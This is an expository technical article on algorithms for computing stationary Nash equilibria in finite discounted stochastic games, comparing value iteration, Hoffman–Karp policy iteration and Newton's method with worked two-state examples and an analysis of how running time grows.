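# Computing Nash equilibria of finite discounted stochastic games: algorithms, and how their running time grows with states, players and the discount factor

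## The game, the equilibrium to be found, and the size of the problem

A stochastic game models several players who interact over many rounds in an environment that changes as they act. In each round, the game is in one of several states, and the players' actions together determine what each player earns in that round and how likely each state is to come next. Players therefore have to weigh earning more now against reaching a state where they can earn more later. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A typical application is a group of firms competing for a market, where prices in one period affect both the firms' profits in that period and the market they face in the next.

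Solving such a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Game theorists have known since 1964 that when players discount later payoffs and the numbers of players, states and actions are finite, there is always an equilibrium in which each player chooses actions based only on the current state. The difficulty of computing such an equilibrium depends on the kind of game, the numbers of states, players and actions, and how much weight the players give to the future.

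### The model

A finite discounted stochastic game has n players, S states and a finite set of actions for each player. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, assume without loss of generality that each player's action set is the same in every state. When the players take the joint action a in state s, player i receives the payoff rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Each round of delay multiplies a payoff by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

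Play proceeds as Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, sets it out. Everyone knows the current state. Each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices, everyone then learns the joint action, the payoffs accrue, and chance draws the next state from P. Player i wants to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …

Some authors multiply this sum by 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average on the same scale as a single round's payoff. Sorin does this and writes λ for 1 − γ. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) also normalises, but uses λ for the discount factor itself. A value or error tolerance in normalised units must be divided by 1 − γ before it can be compared with one for the plain sum.

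Shapley's games had a positive probability of stopping in every round instead of a discount factor. Raghavan points out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the two analyses are equivalent. If the game continues with probability γ after each round, play reaches round t with probability γᵗ, so the expected total payoff is the discounted sum.

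### Strategies and their values

A player's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) distinguish such history-dependent strategies from Markovian strategies, which use only the current state and the round number, and stationary strategies, which use only the current state. A stationary strategy can be written compactly as one probability for each action in each state. It is pure if it puts all the probability on one action in each state. In a game with a known last round, stationary strategies are typically not good enough, because the right action depends on how many rounds remain. This reason does not apply to an infinite discounted game, where the prospects from a given state are the same in round 5 as in round 500.

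Suppose every player has settled on a stationary strategy, and call the whole profile π. The value Vᵢ(s) is the discounted total that player i can expect when play starts in state s. It equals the expected payoff of the first round plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next:

Vᵢ(s) = rᵢ(s, π) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π) Vᵢ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and rᵢ(s, π) and P(s′ | s, π) average the payoffs and transition probabilities over the actions that π prescribes. For each player this is a system of S linear equations in S unknowns. It always has exactly one solution. In matrix form the system is (I − γP)Vᵢ = rᵢ, and because each row of P sums to one and γ is below one, the diagonal entry of every row of I − γP outweighs all the others together, so the matrix has an inverse. Evaluating a given profile is thus routine. If the players share a discount factor they also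 share the matrix, and a single elimination, of the order of S³ operations, serves all of them.

### The equilibrium condition

A stationary equilibrium, which economists call a Markov perfect equilibrium, is a profile of stationary strategies from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the starting state. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Checking either condition by testing every possible deviation is infeasible because there are too many. A player with three actions in each of 100 states has 3¹⁰⁰ pure stationary strategies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and can also deviate to strategies that randomise or depend on the history.

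Fortunately it is enough to look one round ahead. For each state s, define the stage game as the one-shot game in which the joint action a gives player i

rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

that is, today's payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. A profile is a stationary equilibrium exactly when the action probabilities it prescribes at each state form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game there, with the profile's own values standing in for the future.

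One half of this is immediate. If a player could gain in some stage game, the same player could make that change in the first round, return to the old strategy afterwards, and come out ahead in the whole game. The other half rules out the possibility that a long, coordinated sequence of changes pays off although no single change does. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, has a short argument for it. Let player i deviate in any way at all, including ways that depend on history. Since no one-round change helps, in every round the expected payoff plus γ times the value of the next state is at most the value of the current state. Multiply the inequality for round t by γᵗ and add them all up. The value terms cancel from one round to the next, and what remains is that the deviator's total is at most Vᵢ at the starting state. (If each round leaves room for a gain of ε, the same sum leaves room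 for ε/(1 − γ) in total.)

Deng and colleagues reach the equivalence by another route, which many algorithms also take. If the strategies of everyone except player i are fixed, the others' behaviour becomes part of the environment, and player i faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a stochastic game with one player. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, used the same observation in an existence proof for two-player games. In an MDP, the best achievable values are the only solution to the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value equal to the highest available sum of today's payoff and the discounted value of the next state. If player i cannot gain by changing strategy for one round, the current values satisfy this equation, so the current strategy is a best response.

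Equilibria are hard to compute because the condition is circular. The stage games depend on the values, the values depend on the strategies, and the strategies must be equilibria of the stage games.

### A two-state example

Raghavan gives a game small enough to solve by hand. It is zero-sum: whatever the row player receives, the column player pays. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1 the row player's payoffs and the transitions are:

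| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, stay in state 1 | 0, go to state 2 |
| Row 2 | 0, go to state 2 | 1, stay in state 1 |

Every payoff in state 2 is 0 and the game never leaves that state, so its value is 0. Let v be the value of state 1 to the row player. The stage game in state 1 has 3 + 0.5v and 1 + 0.5v on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Both players have to randomise. If the row player picks row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is p(3 + 0.5v) against column 1 and (1 − p)(1 + 0.5v) against column 2. The row player guarantees the most by making these equal, which gives p = (1 + 0.5v)/(4 + v) and a guaranteed payoff of (3 + 0.5v)(1 + 0.5v)/(4 + v). This payoff has to equal v itself. Multiplying out,

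4v + v² = 3 + 2v + 0.25v², or 0.75v² + 2v − 3 = 0.

The positive root is v = (√13 − 2)/1.5 ≈ 1.0704. The other root, about −3.74, cannot be the game's value because the row player never receives less than zero. At the solution, p = (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.303, and by symmetry the column player chooses column 1 with the same probability. The value is irrational although all the data are simple fractions, so a solver that uses only fractions can approximate it but cannot represent it exactly.

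The example also shows why the stage games have to use the profile's own values. Players who ignored the future would treat state 1 as an ordinary matrix game, whose value is 0.75, and each would choose the first action with probability 1/4. If they repeat that mix in every round, the row player's discounted total is 12/11, or about 1.09, but the column player can cut it to 6/7, or about 0.86, by always choosing column 1. The prospect of another round in state 1 adds the same amount to both diagonal entries, so their ratio falls below 3 to 1 and the equilibrium mix shifts towards the first action.

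### Why an equilibrium exists

Shapley's proof for zero-sum games uses an operation that takes any guess at the value of each state, builds the stage games from it, and returns their values as the new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d at every state, the payoffs of the corresponding stage games differ by at most γd, and so do their values. Because γ < 1, the operation is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. That fixed point is the value of the game, and each player can secure it by playing an optimal strategy of the corresponding stage game at each state. The values are therefore unique, though the optimal strategies need not be.

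The argument breaks down once the players' interests are not strictly opposed. A one-shot game of that sort can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, so the stage game no longer has a single value from which to define a contraction. In back-to-back papers in the same journal, Fink (*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, 1964) and Takahashi (*Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, 1964) nevertheless proved that every finite discounted game with any number of players has a stationary equilibrium. Fink let each player have a different discount factor. Takahashi kept Shapley's stopping probabilities and allowed infinitely many actions, provided that the action sets are compact and that payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous.

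Sorin's version of the proof for n players applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to stationary strategy profiles. Each profile determines values, which define a stage game at each state. The proof maps the profile to the set of profiles made up of every player's best replies in these stage games. This set is convex, because a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, and it varies with the starting profile as the theorem requires, because the values are continuous in the strategies. The theorem then guarantees a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies. By the stage-game condition, such a profile is a stationary equilibrium.

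Farina and Deng and colleagues use a variant with an explicit formula, modelled on one that John Nash devised for one-shot games. Let gᵢ(s, a) be the amount by which player i would gain from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current strategy, or zero if there is no gain. The new probability of that action is

(πᵢ(s, a) + gᵢ(s, a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b in that state. The formula moves probability towards actions that beat the current strategy. It is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that it leaves unchanged. To see that this profile is an equilibrium, suppose that some action still offered a gain. The current value is an average over the actions in use, so if one action does better than the average, some action in use must do worse. The numerator for the worse action stays the same while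 the denominator exceeds one, its probability falls, and the profile was not a fixed point after all.

A contraction proof also provides an algorithm, because repeating the operation from any starting point converges to the answer at a known rate. The theorems of Kakutani and Brouwer guarantee that a fixed point exists but do not give a way to find it, and repeating the formula above may not converge. Deng and colleagues chose Brouwer's theorem because proofs based on Kakutani's do not in general show how hard the fixed point is to find.

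All of this depends on discounting. Asadi and Chatterjee note that if players care about their long-run average payoff instead, even near-optimal play in a zero-sum game can require unlimited memory. For games with more players, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) lists as a foundational open problem whether every finite stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Such a payoff is roughly one that a single strategy profile sustains as an approximate equilibrium over all sufficiently long horizons.

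### Which kind of game

The choice of algorithm depends first on what has to happen at a single state once the future values are known.

With one player, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the player can choose the action with the highest total expected discounted payoff in each state, without randomising. Games with more players contain many MDPs, because finding one player's best response to the others' fixed strategies means solving one.

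A two-player zero-sum game has one value to find per state, because one player's value is minus the other's. In a turn-based game, at most one player has a choice in each state, so each stage game reduces to taking a maximum or a minimum, and again nobody needs to randomise. Raghavan uses the older name, games of perfect information. In a simultaneous-move game, which computer scientists call concurrent, both players may choose at once, as in state 1 of the example. Each stage game is then a matrix game, which linear programming can solve, and optimal play generally involves mixing.

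A general-sum game is one whose payoffs need not sum to zero. If its players move simultaneously, their strategies at each state must form a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot general-sum game, and when there are several equilibria, the choice among them affects the values at other states. Such a game is at least as hard to solve as a one-shot game because, as Deng and colleagues observe, a stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game. Taking turns helps less than in the zero-sum case. The player who moves can still choose an action that maximizes their own value, but actions that tie for that player may be worth very different amounts to the others, so the tie must be broken in a way that is consistent with the rest of the equilibrium.

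The zero-sum property is useful only with two players. Adding a dummy player who has no choices and receives minus the total of the other players' payoffs makes any general-sum game zero-sum. A three-player zero-sum game is therefore no easier to solve in general than a two-player general-sum game.

### Counting states, players and actions

Suppose each of n players has A actions in each of S states. A stationary equilibrium consists of A probabilities and one value for every player in every state, which makes S·n·(A + 1) unknowns. The description of the game is much larger. There are Aⁿ joint actions, and each one in each state has a probability for every possible next state, which makes S²·Aⁿ transition probabilities. There are also n·S·Aⁿ payoffs.

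A game with 100 states, three players and three actions per player has 100·3·4 = 1,200 unknowns and 100²·3³ = 270,000 transition probabilities. Adding a fourth player adds 400 unknowns but triples the number of transition probabilities. The table varies the number of players, with 100 states and three actions per player throughout.

| Players | Unknowns | Transition probabilities | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
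| 2 | 800 | 90,000 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 270,000 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 810,000 | 32,400 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 590,490,000 | 59,049,000 |

The number of unknowns grows linearly with the number of players, but the size of the input grows exponentially. With ten players, the transition probabilities alone take up about 4.7 gigabytes at eight bytes each, so even reading them once means processing more than half a billion numbers. The input grows more slowly with the number of states. Doubling the states to 200 doubles the unknowns and quadruples the transition probabilities. Many practical games are also sparse, meaning that each joint action can lead to only a few next states. If there are at most k of these, the number of transition probabilities falls from S²·Aⁿ to S·k·Aⁿ, which is still exponential in the number of players.

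### The effective horizon

The discount factor γ is a single number in the input, yet it can matter as much as the rest of the input combined. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the total. It is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rounds beyond the horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight. Leaving out only 1% of the weight requires looking ahead 44, 459 and 4,603 rounds respectively.

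A long horizon makes the problem harder in three ways. Values can be as large as the biggest payoff times the horizon, so a fixed absolute error is harder to reach. Contractions converge more slowly, because each step shrinks the error only by the factor γ, which is close to 1. The values also become more sensitive to the strategies. For the Nash-style formula above, Deng and colleagues bound how much the output can change after a small change in the profile, with a bound proportional to the square of the horizon. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises this bound a hundredfold, though it is a worst-case bound and may overstate the sensitivity in a particular game.

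Computer scientists measure the size of an input by the number of digits needed to write it down. Writing γ = 0.999999 takes only five more digits than writing γ = 0.9, but the horizon grows from ten rounds to a million. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the horizon is therefore fast for any fixed discount factor, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of digits of γ as γ approaches one.

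## Two-player zero-sum games: value iteration

Repeating the operation from Shapley's existence proof computes the value of a two-player zero-sum game. Later authors call this method value iteration, successive approximation or Shapley's algorithm.

### The procedure

Let v(s) be the current guess at what state s is worth to the row player. The algorithm, as Vrieze (1987) sets it out in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, has five steps:

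1. Choose any starting guess, for example zero in every state.
2. For each state s, build the stage game, with the current guess as the value of the next state. Call the row player's payoff for actions a and b M(a, b).
3. Solve each of these matrix games, recording its value and an optimal mix for each player.
4. Replace the guess at every state by the value of its stage game.
5. Stop if the guesses have changed little enough, and use the mixes from step 3 as strategies. Otherwise return to step 2.

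A sweep is one pass through steps 2 to 4. Step 3 solves a linear program for each state to find probabilities xₐ and the largest number w such that Σ xₐ M(a, b) ≥ w for every column b. This w is the value of the stage game, and the probabilities are the row player's optimal mix. The dual gives the column player's optimal mix, so one program per state is enough for both players.

If the starting guess is zero, the guess after n sweeps is the value of the game when it ends after n rounds. Any other starting guess acts as a final payoff when play stops. The error after n sweeps therefore comes only from the rounds after the nth, whose discount weights sum to γⁿ/(1 − γ).

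### Why the error shrinks

The contraction proof rests on a fact about ordinary matrix games: if two games have the same number of rows and columns, their values differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof. Let x be an optimal mix for the row player in game A, and y an optimal mix for the column player in game B. Because x guarantees the value of A against anything, xAy is at least val A. Because y holds the row player down to the value of B, xBy is at most val B. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

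val A − val B ≤ x(A − B)y.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the differences between corresponding entries of A and B, so it cannot exceed the largest difference. Swapping A and B gives the same bound in the other direction.

This fact completes Shapley's argument that a sweep multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, whatever the guesses are. A sweep leaves the true value of the game unchanged, so taking it as one of the guesses shows that every sweep multiplies the largest error in the other by at most γ.

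The contraction argument also holds for the games in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026), where both players can end the game for a terminal payment and the discount factor varies with the state. Each sweep then cuts off the stage-game value at the terminal payments. Cutting off two numbers at the same limits never moves them further apart, so the update is still a contraction. When payoffs are bounded, the largest discount factor in any state replaces γ.

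The true error is unknown while the algorithm runs, but the size of the last change puts a limit on it. Let E be the largest error after a sweep and D the largest change that the sweep made. The error before the sweep was at most E + D, and the sweep multiplied it by at most γ, so E ≤ γ(E + D). Rearranging gives the stopping rule

E ≤ γD/(1 − γ).

The factor in front of D is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 999 for γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, a program that stops when the values change by less than 0.001 may therefore still be wrong by almost 1, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a last change below about 0.00001. Errors from solving the linear programs inexactly also accumulate. If each stage-game value is off by up to η, the resulting error can reach η/(1 − γ), so a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can leave an error of 10⁻³ at γ = 0.999.

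### The number of sweeps and the cost of each

After n sweeps, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. Reducing the error by a factor of a million therefore takes at most ln(10⁶)/ln(1/γ) sweeps, rounded up. For γ close to one, this is about 13.8 times the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

Building the stage games takes one multiplication for each transition probability. With S states and A actions per player in each state, that is S²·A² multiplications per sweep. Solving the stage games takes S linear programs per sweep, each with A + 1 unknowns and A + 1 constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. The table gives the totals for a game with 100 states and three actions per player.

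| γ | Sweeps | Linear programs | Multiplications to build stage games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 132 | 13,200 | 12 million |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 137,500 | 124 million |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 1,380,900 | 1.24 billion |

For an absolute error of ε the horizon enters a second time. If no single payoff exceeds R in size, a starting guess of zero is wrong by at most R/(1 − γ), and the number of sweeps needed is at most about

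(1/(1 − γ)) · ln(R/((1 − γ)ε)).

If solving one linear program takes time L(A), the total running time is the number of iterations times (S²·A² + S·L(A)). This is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and roughly proportional to the horizon. Doubling the number of states quadruples the time needed to build the stage games but only doubles the number of linear programs. In a sparse game with at most k next states for each joint action, S·A²·k replaces S²·A², and doubling the number of states only doubles the total time.

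Federgruen points out that the size of each linear program depends only on the number of actions, not on the number of states S. The competing methods of the time had to solve a system of at least S equations at every step. In a large game, value iteration can therefore be competitive even if it needs many more sweeps than those methods need steps.

### A run of the algorithm

In the two-state example from the previous section, only the value of state 1 is unknown. Both players mix there, so we can compute the new guess from the current guess v with the formula (3 + γv)(1 + γv)/(4 + 2γv) instead of a linear program. Starting from zero with γ = 0.5, Raghavan obtains 3/4, then 297/304, then about 1.0433. The table lists later guesses and compares them with the exact value, about 1.0704.

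| Sweep | Guess | True error | Error limit from the stopping rule | Error as a share of the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0704 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7500 | 0.3204 | 0.7500 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.9770 | 0.0934 | 0.2270 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 1.0433 | 0.0270 | 0.0663 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 1.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.0192 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 1.0681 | 0.0023 | 0.0056 | 0.289 |

Each sweep here reduces the error to 29% of its previous size, so 12 sweeps are enough to reduce it by a factor of a million. The contraction proof guarantees only that each sweep halves the error, and at that rate the same reduction would take 20 sweeps.

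Federgruen's inequality explains the difference. Suppose the guess for state 1 is off by a small amount d. The two diagonal entries of the stage game are then off by γd, and the zeros, which correspond to moving to state 2, are exact. The error in the stage-game value is an average of these errors under nearly optimal mixes, so it is close to γd times the probability that play stays in state 1. Each player chooses the first action with probability 0.303, so their choices match, and play stays in state 1, with probability 0.303² + 0.697² ≈ 0.578. The local rate is 0.5 × 0.578 ≈ 0.289.

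Raising γ to 0.99 changes the speed of convergence much less than one would expect from the longer horizon. The value rises to about 1.712, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.365, and play stays in state 1 with probability 0.537. Each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.53, so about 22 sweeps reduce it a millionfold, whereas the general bound guarantees that reduction only after 1,375. Even without discounting (γ = 1), the iteration converges to √3, with the error multiplied by about 0.54 per sweep.

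### When the discount factor sets the speed

The same reasoning applies to any game in which the optimal mixes are unique. Close to the solution, each sweep replaces the error at a state with γ times the expected error at the next state under optimal play. Errors disappear quickly if play soon reaches states whose values are already correct. If play can stay forever among states whose values are still wrong, only the discount factor reduces the error.

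If state 2 gives the row player a payoff of 1 in every round instead of 0, value iteration becomes slow again. At γ = 0.99, state 2 is then worth 100, and the algorithm's estimates are 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, with an error of exactly 100 × 0.99ⁿ after n sweeps. After the 22 sweeps that solved the original game, the estimate is only about 19.8. The general bound on the number of sweeps is therefore tight, and a single state that play never leaves is enough to attain it.

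Kushner and Chamberlain, in *Finite State Stochastic Games*, studied pursuit games that stop when the pursuer captures the evader. They proved that value iteration converges without discounting if, whatever the players do, the probability of capture within N rounds is at least some fixed positive number, where N is the number of states before capture. The chance of capture ensures convergence, as a discount factor would, and the speed depends on how long the players can delay capture.

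Value iteration can thus converge slowly when the discount factor is high, but whether it does depends on the transitions. Plain value iteration should be fast in a game that ends soon or quickly reaches states with known values. A market that two firms share indefinitely is a less favourable case, because most of the value comes from states that play keeps revisiting.

### Bounds from the smallest and largest change

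Much of the slow error in a long-running game is the same in every state, and a simple correction can remove it. Let m be the smallest change that the last sweep made at any state and M the largest, counting decreases as negative. Vrieze gives the bounds

v(s) + γm/(1 − γ) ≤ true value at s ≤ v(s) + γM/(1 − γ),

where v is the guess after the sweep. To see why the lower bound holds, suppose the row player keeps using the mixes from the last sweep. One round of these mixes, followed by the old guesses as a final payment, yields at least the new guesses. The new guesses exceed the old ones by at least m, so using them as the final payment instead adds at least γm. A second round adds a further γ²m, and so on, for a total of γm/(1 − γ). The argument for the column player and the upper bound is the same.

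The row player's mixed strategies from the last iteration therefore guarantee at least the lower bound against any opponent, and the column player's hold the row player to at most the upper bound. Each strategy is within γ(M − m)/(1 − γ) of optimal. The midpoint of the two bounds is a better estimate of the value than v, with an error of at most half that amount.

In a game with a single state, M and m are equal, so the bounds coincide after one sweep. If the state's matrix game has value c, the first guess is c, the correction adds γc/(1 − γ), and the sum c/(1 − γ) is the exact value. In the two-state example with a payoff of 1 in state 2, the error that shrinks slowly under plain iteration is common to both states. The gap between the bounds depends only on the difference between the two states' changes, and near the solution it is multiplied by about 0.88 per sweep instead of 0.99.

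The correction works less well if play can settle permanently into separate groups of states. The guesses in different groups may then grow at different speeds, and the gap closes only at the rate γ. Federgruen gives sufficient conditions for avoiding this in games without discounting. He assumes that every pair of pure stationary strategies leads play into a single group of recurring states, and he modifies the transitions so that every state has some chance of repeating, which prevents cycling. The spread of the errors across the S states then shrinks by a fixed factor every S sweeps. In a discounted game whose transitions meet these conditions, it shrinks by the same factor and by a further γ^S. The number of sweeps then grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, because the bounds multiply M − m by γ/(1 − γ). The fixed factor may be close to one if the states communicate only rarely.

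### Updating in place and longer steps

Shapley's algorithm replaces all the values at the end of each sweep. The in-place version, called the Gauss-Seidel method, replaces each value as soon as it is computed and uses the new value for the remaining states. Each sweep still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If every old error is at most E, the first new error is at most γE, and so is each later one, because it is at most γ times an average of errors no larger than E. Kushner (2003) proves that the in-place version converges for discounted zero-sum games, and for long-run average costs under suitable conditions, and reports that it is generally faster.

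The speedup from updating in place depends on the order of the updates. Suppose a game passes through ten states in a fixed order and then ends. Updating in place from the last state to the first solves the game in one sweep, while updating in the order of play takes ten sweeps, as many as the original algorithm. The two-state example has only one value to update, so the in-place and original algorithms are identical there.

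Van der Wal (1975), in *The method of successive approximations for the discounted Markov game*, used stopping times to treat such variants together. Each update solves a game in which the players continue until a stopping rule ends play, with the old guess as the final payoff. Shapley's rule is to stop after one round. In-place updating continues play as long as the next state has already been updated in the current sweep. Van der Wal (1981) later proved in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* that every rule with a guaranteed positive chance of playing at least one round gives a contraction towards the value of the game. Some rules make a single update as hard as the original problem, but in-place updating still requires solving only one matrix game per state. The effective discount factor over an update now differs between states, so van der Wal adjusts the bounds from the smallest and largest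 change by replacing γ with the smallest or largest effective factor, depending on the sign of the change.

Another way to save work is to solve fewer matrix games. Raghavan observes that Shapley's algorithm makes no use of the strategies it computes along the way. Van der Wal's value-oriented method holds the column player's mixed strategies from the current stage games fixed and lets the row player respond for λ successive updates before solving new matrix games. Each update only has to find the best row, which takes no linear program. After an initial averaging over the column player's actions, each update needs S²·A multiplications instead of S²·A². Setting λ = 1 gives Shapley's algorithm, and letting λ go to infinity gives Hoffman and Karp's method, a form of policy iteration. Van der Wal proved convergence for starting guesses from which the values move in only one direction, and Rothblum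 extended the result to all starting guesses in 1979.

In the running example with γ = 0.5 and a starting guess of zero, the column player first chooses column 1 with probability 1/4. Two updates against this mix give 0.75 and then 1.031. Shapley's algorithm solves two matrix games and reaches only 0.977, which is further from the true value of 1.070. A third update against the same mix overshoots to 1.137 because the row player is exploiting an outdated column strategy. The best λ therefore depends on the game and on how much longer it takes to solve a matrix game than to do an update.

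Published comparisons help little with that choice. Raghavan reports tests from Breton's doctoral thesis on random games with 15 states and 15 actions in each state. Shapley's algorithm was better than Hoffman and Karp's at finding near-optimal strategies but worse at finding accurate values, and a Newton-type method was fastest whenever it converged. Raghavan ranks the methods but gives no running times and does not name the machine. The report also covers only one size of game, so it does not show how the ranking changes as the number of states or the horizon grows.

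## Two-player zero-sum games: policy iteration and Newton's method

Each sweep of value iteration extends the horizon by only one round. If most of a game's value comes from payoffs hundreds of rounds away, it can be faster overall to take fewer but slower steps that each compute a strategy's payoff over the whole future. Two classical methods for simultaneous-move games do this. Hoffman and Karp's method fixes one player's strategy and computes the other player's best response. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method fixes both strategies and solves a single system of linear equations, which amounts to Newton's method applied to Shapley's equation.

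### Fixing one player's strategy

Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, developed their method for games that go on forever without discounting. Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues (2018), in *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff*, trace the discounted version to work by Denardo in 1967. It has four steps:

1. Choose any starting guess, for example zero in every state.
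2. Build the stage games from the current guess and find the row player's optimal mix in each.
3. Fix these mixes as the row player's stationary strategy. The column player now faces an MDP. Solve it exactly.
4. Take the values of that MDP as the new guess and return to step 2.

Raghavan and Vrieze both give the mirror image, which fixes the column player's strategy and lets the row player respond.

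Step 2 takes as many operations as a sweep of value iteration, and averaging the transition probabilities over the row player's mixed strategies takes another S²·A² multiplications. Step 3 solves the MDP by policy iteration. Each round solves S linear equations (on the order of S³ operations) and then looks for better actions (S²·A operations), so k rounds add about k(S³ + S²·A) operations.

In the running example with γ = 0.5 and a starting guess of zero, the row player first chooses row 1 with probability 1/4, as a player who ignores the future would. The column player's best response is always to choose column 1, which gives the total of 6/7 ≈ 0.857 found earlier. The next two guesses are 30/29 ≈ 1.034 and 33/31 ≈ 1.065. The mirror-image version approaches the value from above, with guesses of 1.2, 1.091 and 1.074.

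### Fixing both players' strategies

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation*, avoided the MDP. Their method keeps both players' optimal mixes from the stage games and takes the value of that profile as the new guess:

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where r and P are the payoffs and transition probabilities under the two mixes. Each step costs one sweep, another S²·A² multiplications to average the transitions, and one linear solve of about S³/3 multiplications.

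This is Newton's method applied to Shapley's equation, T(v) − v = 0, where T(v) is the result of a sweep from the guess v. Newton's method replaces T by its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting linear equation. A small change in the guess changes the stage-game values by γP times that change, with P taken under the current optimal mixes. The tangent is therefore r + γPv, and setting it equal to v gives the formula above.

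In the running example, the first step gives 12/11, or about 1.0909, the total when both players ignore the future. The second gives 2388/2231, or about 1.0704. The table compares the errors of the three methods, all starting from zero.

| Step | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3204 | 0.2132 | 0.0205 |
| 2 | 0.0934 | 0.0359 | 0.0000045 |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0059 | about 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
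| 4 | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | – |

Hoffman and Karp's method gains surprisingly little over value iteration here. If the row player's mix is slightly wrong, the column player switches entirely to the column that exploits the mistake. The row player's loss is proportional to the error in the mix, which is proportional to the error in the value estimate, so each step multiplies the estimate's error by a nearly constant factor of about 0.16. Reducing the error a millionfold takes 8 steps, each of which requires solving an MDP, compared with 12 sweeps of value iteration.

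In Newton's method, neither player exploits the other's mistake. In equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy leaves the other indifferent among the actions in use, so a slight change to only one player's strategy does not change the total payoff. The remaining error comes from the product of the two players' errors, so each step roughly squares the error. This reasoning requires that the guess is already close to the solution and that the same actions stay in use.

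The advantage over value iteration is much larger when payoffs far in the future matter. Suppose again that state 2 gives a payoff of 1 in every round and γ = 0.99. The first linear solve finds the exact value of state 2, which is 100. The four Newton steps give estimates for state 1 of 99.344, 99.177, 99.136 and 99.1321, and the exact value is 99.1320. These steps reduce the largest error more than a millionfold, while plain value iteration needs 1,375 sweeps for the same reduction.

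### Why Hoffman and Karp's method always converges

Suppose that a sweep from the current guess would not lower the value of any state. The row player's mixes from the stage games secure at least the swept values if play ends after one round with the current guess as the final payment. Since the swept values are no lower than the current guess, playing the same mixes in later rounds secures at least as much. This fixed strategy therefore secures at least the swept values in the infinite game. Like any strategy, it cannot secure more than the value of the game.

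Each new guess lies between the result of a sweep and the true value, and its largest error is at most γ times the old one. The new guess also satisfies the original assumption, because the row player can secure it by repeating the current mixes, and a sweep can only improve on them. The assumption therefore holds after the first step for any starting guess. From then on, the row player's current strategy guarantees a total of at least the current guess, which is useful if the program has to stop early.

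Newton's method lacks this safeguard. Neither player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the value of the strategy profile can be above or below the value of the game, and it can be further from that value than the estimate used to compute the profile.

### How Newton's method can cycle

Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair published a proof in 1973 that the method always converges. Vrieze notes that the proof is wrong and that a counterexample by van der Wal rules out any repair. Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, is the usual reference for the failure. A game with one active state is enough to produce it. Let γ = 3/4, with these payoffs and transitions:

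| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, stay | 6, stay with probability 1/3, otherwise end |
| Row 2 | 2, stay | 1, stay |

The value is 8, which the players achieve by choosing row 1 and column 2. With an initial guess of 0, the stage game is the table of payoffs, and its solution is row 1 and column 1. Playing this pair forever is worth 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12, which becomes the next guess. The stage game then has entries 12 and 9 in the first row and 11 and 10 in the second. Its solution is row 2 and column 2, which is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 if played forever. With a guess of 4, the solution is again row 1 and column 1, so the method alternates between 12 and 4 forever.

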